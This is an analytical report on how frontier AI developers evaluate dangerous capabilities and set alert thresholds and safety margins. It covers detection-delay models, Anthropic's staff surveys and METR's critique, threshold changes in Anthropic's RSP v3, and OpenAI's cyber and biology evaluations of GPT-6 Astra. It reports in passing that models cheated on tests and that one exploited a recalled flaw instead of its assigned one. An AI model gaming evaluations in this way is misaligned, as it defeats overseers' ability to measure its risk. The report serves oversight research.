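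Anthropic has also kept using research tasks whose scores have no maximum. In one, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one, so the task can still distinguish between them. But Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of human work and gives no equivalent for anything higher. Mythos Preview's speed-up was 13 times the highest one with a human equivalent, so its score doesn't show how much closer the model was to automating research.

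### A theoretical model of late warnings

Weak tests can delay evaluators in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyses this delay using a theoretical model and simulations, but contains no data on how well real evaluators detect dangerous capabilities.

They place danger on a single scale. An AI system's true level is $y_t$, the threshold is $y^*$, and the evaluators' estimate $\hat{y}$ is the highest level that any of their tests detects. The sensitivity $r(y)$ describes how thoroughly they test around level $y$. The chance that they notice a crossing is

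$$P(\hat{y} \geq y^*) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing a system that is one unit past the threshold, and a 95% chance only when it is six units past. Doubling the sensitivity raises the chance at one unit to 63% and reduces the distance needed for a 95% chance to three units. Because the model assumes that a test never exaggerates a system's abilities, any error in the estimate makes it too low. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate is on average about two units too low for systems far up the scale.

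Gaps between tests are worse than uniformly weak tests. Suppose evaluators test thoroughly up to level 5, have no tests between 5 and 8, and set the threshold at 6. A system could go from 6 to 8 with no chance of detection, and the estimate would never rise above 5. A developer whose tests are all saturated is in a similar position until it builds harder ones. That can take months, as it did for Zero Energy.

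Bova and colleagues recommend dividing testing effort between tests near the current frontier, which track steady progress, and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how far a system can get unnoticed. They attribute poor detection mainly to competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress. Competition can keep companies from building good tests or from acting on the results of existing ones.

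The advice is sensible, but developers can't use the equation to work out how late a warning will be, because nobody has measured $r(y)$ for real tests, which the paper acknowledges would be difficult. Using a single scale of danger is also a strong simplification. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results on SecureBio's biology tests could count as a rise or a fall in danger, depending on which tests mattered most.

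### Expert opinion

When tests can't settle a question, developers ask experts. Expert opinions, like test results, can be noisy or biased, but it is often harder to tell by how much. For example, two pandemic experts tried GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, which is too few for a useful margin of error, and people from the same field may overlook the same things. The most useful part of such an exercise is probably the specific failures the experts describe, since other people can check them.

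Forecasting panels may have an advantage because their predictions can be checked against outcomes. Experts and experienced forecasters expected models to more than double novices' success rate in Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no such gain. They probably overestimated how much models would help people, but most forecasters have underestimated how fast models would improve on benchmarks. An evaluator therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction. Many of the most important questions, such as whether a model would enable an attack, may also never have an observable answer that could be used to score the forecasts.

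### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic relied heavily on staff opinion to judge how close Claude Opus 4.6 was to automating AI research. The model had passed the 0.6 line and had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in another internal set. The company therefore asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools and software, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not. They said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

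In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. They had several objections:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.
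- METR doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work accurately, because its own trials with software developers had shown how hard this is.
- The sample was small. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff, unanimity would still allow about 17% of all staff to disagree.
- The wording could have influenced the answers. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
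- Five people had initially given a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.

METR considered the answer options, the doubts about staff's judgement and the miscount significant problems, and the other three minor. One of those three, the follow-up, may deserve more weight. Even if every conversation was neutral, Anthropic gave only people who might have overestimated the model a chance to revise their answers, so the follow-up removed overestimates without correcting underestimates.

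The reviewers also objected to the argument Anthropic based on the survey, because a model that can't fully automate research could still speed it up dramatically, for instance by doing all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction.

METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it can't justify the original decision.

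METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest", which the company had left out when describing the survey's question about improvements to the software around the model. METR published a second version of its review that assumed these corrections. The corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but don't make the survey more informative.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and this time did not follow up with them. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen after clarifying conversations, as earlier numbers had.

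Without the follow-up, the two surveys had similar results. Five of 16 people initially rated Opus 4.6 at 50% or more. Four of 18 said this of Mythos Preview, or five if the person who thought it was already a replacement was not one of the four. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's improvement larger than its previous trend. With so few respondents, who may have differed between the surveys, the surveys can't detect the difference between the two models, so they are unlikely to measure the distance to the threshold reliably.

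Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on its experience of using the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, talked to employees and observed their work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement to outsiders, and published several examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, many with identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result. These examples show real weaknesses, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate its conclusion, so they don't show how often the model fails.

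By August 2026, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it as measuring how many of the company's past technical problems a model can correctly diagnose, leaving out those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. An unreleased internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic believed that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The gap is about 22 points, but the 85% is a judgement, like the earlier 0.6. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic still thought its models were below the threshold for automated research but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

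### What developers disclose

METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic gave it non-public information. Other readers depend on what developers publish. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists 28 things a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organisations. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

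*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three came out before STREAM did.

| What STREAM covers | Examples of what it asks for | What Reed and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
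| Relevance to a threat | Threat model, a sample question, scores that would rule a capability in or out | No report gave a sample question |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, answer format, how graders worked | OpenAI clearly explained its changes to ProtocolQA |
| Elicitation | Model version, safeguards in place, prompts and tools | No report fully described its elicitation |
| Performance | Average scores, margins of error, number of runs | Only Google DeepMind gave labelled intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test |
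| Baselines | Human scores and how the developer obtained them | Google DeepMind gave no human scores for that test, but the other two did |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, results that would have changed it, disagreements | No report specified what would have changed its conclusion |

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude 4 reports at least partly met about half of the criteria that applied to them, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

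Some of the missing details would change how a reader interprets the results. OpenAI asked models to choose one correct answer to each question on the Virology Capabilities Test and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later used its recommended version, which asks for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format was probably hiding the difference between the models, and a confidence interval around the original scores would not have revealed this.

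Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. With 33 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, even if the questions are all independent. Readers could work out that margin from the number of questions, but without an example they couldn't judge whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

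STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test. Reed and colleagues also had to make some subjective judgements and examined only three reports, all now more than a year old. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, for example, explains how the company calculated the error bars on its index and describes two new ways the model cheated on tests.

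Developers may find it hardest to specify in advance what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that it could still publish a non-binding set of results that would indicate a higher level of risk. As of July 2026, the safety frameworks of leading developers still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

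## Warning levels and safety margins

If a developer waits for proof that a model has reached a capability threshold, its safeguards may come too late. Several developers therefore plan to respond when a model's results reach a lower alert threshold, which should happen first. The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is the safety margin.

### What the margin has to cover

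A test result can be too low by chance, and weak elicitation can lower it further. Models also keep improving until the developer tests them again. If the dangerous level is a time horizon of $T$ hours, an alert threshold that allows for all of this is

$$A = \frac{T}{2^{\,e + g + t/d}}$$

Here $e$ is the measurement error and $g$ is the elicitation gap, both in doublings of the time horizon. The time until the next test is $t$, and the horizon's doubling time is $d$.

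Suppose specialists decide that a horizon of 160 hours is dangerous. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling. Suppose also that better elicitation would add another doubling. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the developer tests every six months, progress between tests adds about 1.7 doublings. The alert threshold should then be about 13 hours, less than a tenth of the dangerous level. Testing every three months would raise it to about 22 hours. A developer that needs several months to build its safeguards has to add that time to $t$, which lowers the threshold again.

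Uncertainty about the dangerous level can matter even more. If specialists can only place it between 40 and 640 hours, a cautious developer has to start from 40, and the alert threshold for six-monthly tests falls to about three hours. The best models had passed that threshold by January 2026. Once every leading model has set off the alert, developers can't use it to tell a model near the dangerous level from one far below it.

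### Google's alert thresholds

In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), each Critical Capability Level has an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach that level before Google's next full assessment. Google can base the threshold on test scores, expert assessments and other information.

The time between full assessments varies. Google runs one before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It fully assesses a later version only if the model has meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also run its early warning tests more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress is too fast for the existing "safety buffer".

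When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually means safeguards. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when an alert has come much too early. But Google sets the threshold, judges the distance and decides whether to change the threshold, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. The framework doesn't specify the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level or list the models that have triggered an alert, so readers can't use it to check whether past alerts came early enough.

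The April version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which concern "significant" harm, whereas the critical levels concern "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, explains that a tracked level marks a less dangerous capability that needs its own safeguards, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a dangerous capability may be near. The reviewer welcomes the earlier safeguards but criticises Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, this is the main difference between the two levels, so it is hard to tell how much warning the tracked level gives before a model reaches the critical one.

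### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's High and Critical levels both describe dangerous capabilities, so High is more than a warning that a model is approaching Critical. The gap between them isn't an allowance for error in measuring either level. In biology, a High model can help a novice create a known threat, while a Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do the whole job itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

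Reaching High can still serve as a warning that Critical is approaching. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI writes that by the time a model reaches High, it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical will demand. The framework gives no estimate of the time between the two levels. In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and announced about six months later, in August, that it could not rule out Critical. This is only one case, and OpenAI made both decisions as precautions.

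Some thresholds come too late to serve as warnings. OpenAI would consider a model Critical for self-improvement if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent. Google has a similar threshold, which a model reaches once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result.

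Google plans to watch for this threshold partly by tracking its own research. It doesn't expect other groups to work much harder than it does at using AI for AI research, so the elicitation gap should be smaller here than in biology or cybersecurity.

### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. These developers would start with inexpensive benchmarks, some of general ability and some related to biology, hacking or AI research. A developer could skip fuller tests only if every score was below its cut-off and it hadn't specially trained its models on biological or chemical data.

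METR recommends setting the cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and earlier leading models. For ProtocolQA, it gives reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, but leaves the cut-off blank for each company to fill in.

Once a company has moved to fuller tests, it would repeat them whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every six months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. For example, using three times the compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. Before each larger training run, the company would have to argue that the new model would not pass a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and get a third party to approve the argument.

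The template also has companies publish two kinds of score for their dangerous-capability thresholds. One is an early warning score, below which the company is confident that a model lacks the capability. The other is the company's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The difference between them would be a published safety margin, which outsiders could compare with the scores of real models. None of the other designs described here would make the margin so easy to check.

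The low-effort tests are of little use to the leading developers, whose models exceed the reference scores. METR warns that its suggestions for fuller testing may also be inadequate for these developers.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must compare each large-scale risk with predetermined risk tiers immediately before release. It must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in its evaluations and possible weaknesses in its safeguards. The developer runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, starting before training.

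The Code also addresses how much time remains before models reach a dangerous level. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes discussions between the European Commission and the Code's signatories. Under a central proposal, each developer would estimate when a future model may exceed the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The Commission is also considering industry-wide forecasts.

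An estimated date for when a model will reach a dangerous capability is more useful for planning safeguards than a test score, and pooling developers' forecasts would make that date depend less on one company's view of its own progress. But most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If developers make the same mistake, their dates will be too late, so the forecasts need a safety margin too.

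### Anthropic's tests at fixed multiples

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards. The company later summarised it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. This policy had the most explicit numbers. Anthropic planned to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold and after every three months of other improvements, and to keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the dangerous level.

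Suppose a model barely passes as safe, with exactly the sixfold buffer. If the next test comes after a fourfold increase, only a factor of 1.5 is left to cover measurement error and weak elicitation. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated that most techniques for improving a finished model were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so overlooking a single technique could use up the rest of the buffer. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its tests had in fact lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

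Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same update. It acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered this a minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

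Under the new rules, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month limit to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made its teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a good reason, since hurried testing increases the elicitation gap. But with a longer interval, the margin has to cover more progress between tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six.

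### Version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Previously, a model that crossed a threshold required a specified set of safeguards, and Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. The thresholds remain, but the strongest safeguards attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers its models' capabilities, the threats, the safeguards, the overall level of risk, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold.

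Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

Anthropic undertook the rewrite partly because it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. It also argued that one company might be unable to provide some future safeguards, and cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". It also worried that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

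Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause, which would have badly hurt the company and, Karnofsky thought, done little to benefit the public. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the pressure. The same problem could affect an alert threshold, because a wide margin gives little protection if the people who decide whether a model has reached the threshold have strong reasons to say no.

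### Whether the lines moved as models approached

Critics object that Anthropic changed its commitments just as they were about to matter. The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case:

| Date | Change to the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits this into two: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
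| February 2026 | It keeps only the higher one, now defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | It clarifies that this means twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | It clarifies that a constant or slowing rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic didn't simply escape this obligation, because it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models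 without waiting for them to cross the threshold.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another says people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to pause. Karnofsky replies that people should expect a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

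Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, also disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because a public promise to pause makes it more embarrassing to release an unsafe model. They came to see it more favourably because the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors moved ahead without similar safeguards, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They remain concerned that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

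The critics are right about the direction of Anthropic's changes to the automated research threshold. Since February 2026, the company has removed the lower line and ruled out broader readings of the higher one. The timing is weaker evidence about its motives, because a company is most likely to discover that a threshold is badly worded when it has to apply it to a real model. The July change, for example, addresses a real question about whether AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere is causing runaway progress. But a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing a line would also have good reason to raise such questions then.

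### No margin derived from data

None of these designs includes a safety margin whose size comes from data. Anthropic once had a number but couldn't show that its tests met it. Google refers to a buffer without giving its size, METR leaves blanks, and OpenAI doesn't state the distance between its levels. The Code of Practice lists considerations for developers to weigh but doesn't give a method for calculating the margin.

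The largest outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. It also recommends a more basic step, that each company state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining this limit.

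Even perfect data about tests can't determine the safety margin unless the developer sets a limit on the chance of a late warning. A developer that accepts a 10% chance can use a narrower margin than one that accepts 1%. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of stating a numerical limit.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. The median was closest to best practice in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, but even the best combination of existing practices scored only 39% there. The scores involve subjective judgement and measure whether commitments exist rather than how good they are. They predate the 2026 versions of Google's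 and Anthropic's policies.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders need change logs that explain each change in order to tell sensible revisions from retreats. Anthropic publishes such a log, so its changes are easy to trace. Other companies may have changed their thresholds with less notice.

### Warning too early or too late

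A wide safety margin means applying burdensome safeguards to models that may be harmless. When Anthropic applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, the work involved many parts of the company, and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate customers. Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort, although Anthropic considers the overall burden on the company reasonable.

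A narrow safety margin can give no warning. For example, an alert set at one completed attack on the UK's Zero Energy network would not have gone off before GPT-6 Astra succeeded there, because GPT-5.6 Sol had never completed one.

One way to compare the two errors is to act when

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and $C$ is the cost of the safeguards. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 0.1%. This favours wide margins for catastrophic risks. But developers can rarely estimate $p$ to within a factor of ten, and the rule leaves out the effect of false alarms on later warnings.

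Karnofsky takes that effect seriously, and expects that a company that slowed down alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. The early designers of these policies hoped for a line that models would cross while there was still time to prevent serious risk, but only once the evidence was strong enough to persuade governments. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line to meet both conditions.

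Developers can make a wide margin much less burdensome by attaching a modest response to the first alert. In METR's template, a high score on an easy-to-run benchmark leads first to better tests. In 2024, Anthropic similarly turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. Its current policy has no such checkpoint for automated research, but Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

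## Three published judgements near a threshold

Without a safety margin derived from data, developers have had to judge their models case by case. In three areas, the public record is now long enough to compare their methods with what happened. In cybersecurity, OpenAI suspected that a model had crossed the company's highest threshold and then showed that it had. In biology, no acceptable test could show that a model had crossed such a threshold. In automated AI research, a developer can watch its models do the real work but must still estimate how much they contribute.

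### Cyberattack

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of results, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent internal tests and expert assessments. It published no scores at that point.

OpenAI published the details when it released the model on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six sets of automated tests, as well as assessments by its own experts and by the security company Irregular. OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for the High threshold because models had saturated them.

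The most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw, the code that fixed it and some standard tools, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Software records how far the model gets on a scale of 16 markers. A flaw counts as fully solved if the model takes complete control of the program in any of five attempts.

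Astra could get a perfect score under this rule without succeeding on every attempt. A model that succeeded on 56% of independent attempts at each flaw would have an even chance of scoring 100%. But Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark was clearly too easy to show Astra's limit.

OpenAI also suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded by using it. Attackers can also use published flaws against software that hasn't been updated, but the Critical threshold concerns flaws that are still unknown.

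OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra took complete control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used far fewer tokens. Memory of the flaws can't explain that result. The two unknown flaws that Astra found along the way were even better evidence, because nobody had pointed the model to them. All 20 flaws are in one program, though, so the set provides little evidence about other kinds of software.

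The remaining tests include SRE-Bench, in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and Sandbox Bench, in which they attack software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally. Irregular ran three suites of its own: FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges, which test individual skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, solved in at least one of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
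| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, the seven "Elite" challenges | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks), average success rate | 27% | 59% |

Astra is well ahead on every test where either model succeeds at all, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the test. It solved ten times as many Sandbox Bench challenges as Sol and about two and a half times as many on FrontierCyber. On SRE-Bench, even a perfect score would have been less than 50% higher than Sol's. These ratios don't show how far Sol was from Critical. OpenAI gave its biology tests indicative thresholds but describes none for the cyber tests, so no cyber score would have meant Critical by itself.

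Grading can also make a model look less capable than it is. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws, OpenAI discovered that the public grading software could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. This artificially capped scores, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check the results. On ExploitGym, a success counts only if the model used the intended flaw. That rule makes sense for measuring a particular skill and discouraging cheating, but it could understate the danger.

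#### The expert tests

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a task close to the one in the threshold. Working in a laboratory, it had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened, and use them to break in. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents.

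Astra succeeded against both targets. The browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of the products.

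These results settled the question, which benchmark scores could not do. They leave much less to infer than a proxy does, because the flaws were real and previously unknown, the software was widely used, and the model chose its own route. The mistake with the browser version is still a useful warning, because if nobody had noticed it, OpenAI would have published a successful attack on a weaker target as an attack on the real one.

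OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems and the experts tested two. Irregular's results add to the evidence. On FrontierCyber, Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", and they tested under different conditions. For example, Irregular kept Astra off the public internet, while OpenAI gave it access. The results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many important systems, and weaker evidence that it can do so in the best-defended ones. On this evidence, OpenAI was right to treat the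 model as Critical, although a strict reading of the threshold could require evidence from more targets.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results almost three months after the release, and they provided further support. They concern a simulated company network, so they are more relevant to the second condition in OpenAI's threshold, which is about carrying out whole attacks.

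### Biological weapons

OpenAI could confirm its suspicions about Astra because a software flaw can be reported and fixed after the test. Biology has no equivalent remedy, and each company's first high rating in that field was a precaution.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. In June, OpenAI said its models were approaching its High capability level in biology and described the steps it was taking. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

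Active Site's laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, is the closest thing to a later check on these decisions. It found no clear effect, which suggests that the 2025 ratings came early rather than late. But the trial was too small to settle the question, and it didn't cover planning an attack or acquiring materials, where a model might help more.

#### The evidence for High

More than a year later, OpenAI was still describing its High rating as precautionary. It ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge on GPT-6 Astra and based the indicative thresholds on the performance of human experts, usually choosing a score that only the top fifth of them reached. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated what the model's score would have been if every refusal had counted as a correct answer.

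| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold. But Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test, and it is above the threshold there only if it would have got at least ten of those right. OpenAI attributes much of the apparent jump since earlier models to Astra's greater tendency to refuse. Testing a version trained not to refuse would have given a more precise result, and OpenAI used such a version for some of its tests of the Critical threshold.

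Another odd result is that Astra fell short on ProtocolQA, which has errors in well-known published procedures, but did better than most experts on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures that scientists wrote from their own practice. The threshold is lower on TroubleshootingBench, so perhaps the experts found the unpublished procedures harder too. Either way, the four tests don't fit a single scale of laboratory skill. OpenAI is considering retiring two of them because they may be saturated.

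OpenAI accepts that studies of people working in a laboratory could change its conclusion. For now, the rating means the company can't show that the model is safe without High safeguards. OpenAI has not shown that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

SecureBio tested Astra separately and got a similar result where the tests overlapped. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio measured 57.8%, leaving out refusals, and OpenAI measured 55.8% with the same preferred question format. The agreement makes a simple error in running the test unlikely, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of danger, because both organisations used SecureBio's questions.

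#### The evidence against Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people. For GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced three tests and kept one earlier test. In all four, the model has to predict laboratory results, and three of the tests use unpublished data.

| What the model predicts | Score OpenAI treats as a warning | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
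|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain animal viruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The experiments posed little risk. For instance, the viruses in the cell-entry study could not reproduce, and the researchers had finished the work before OpenAI asked for the data. The model's task also falls short of designing a threat, because it only has to predict what existing or slightly altered proteins do.

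Astra scored below the warning score on all four tests, but OpenAI calls the warning scores preliminary and says setting them is difficult. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the last it also used the results of a simple statistical method. If the experts had suggested 0.50 for the gene-therapy test instead of 0.60, Astra would have crossed the warning score.

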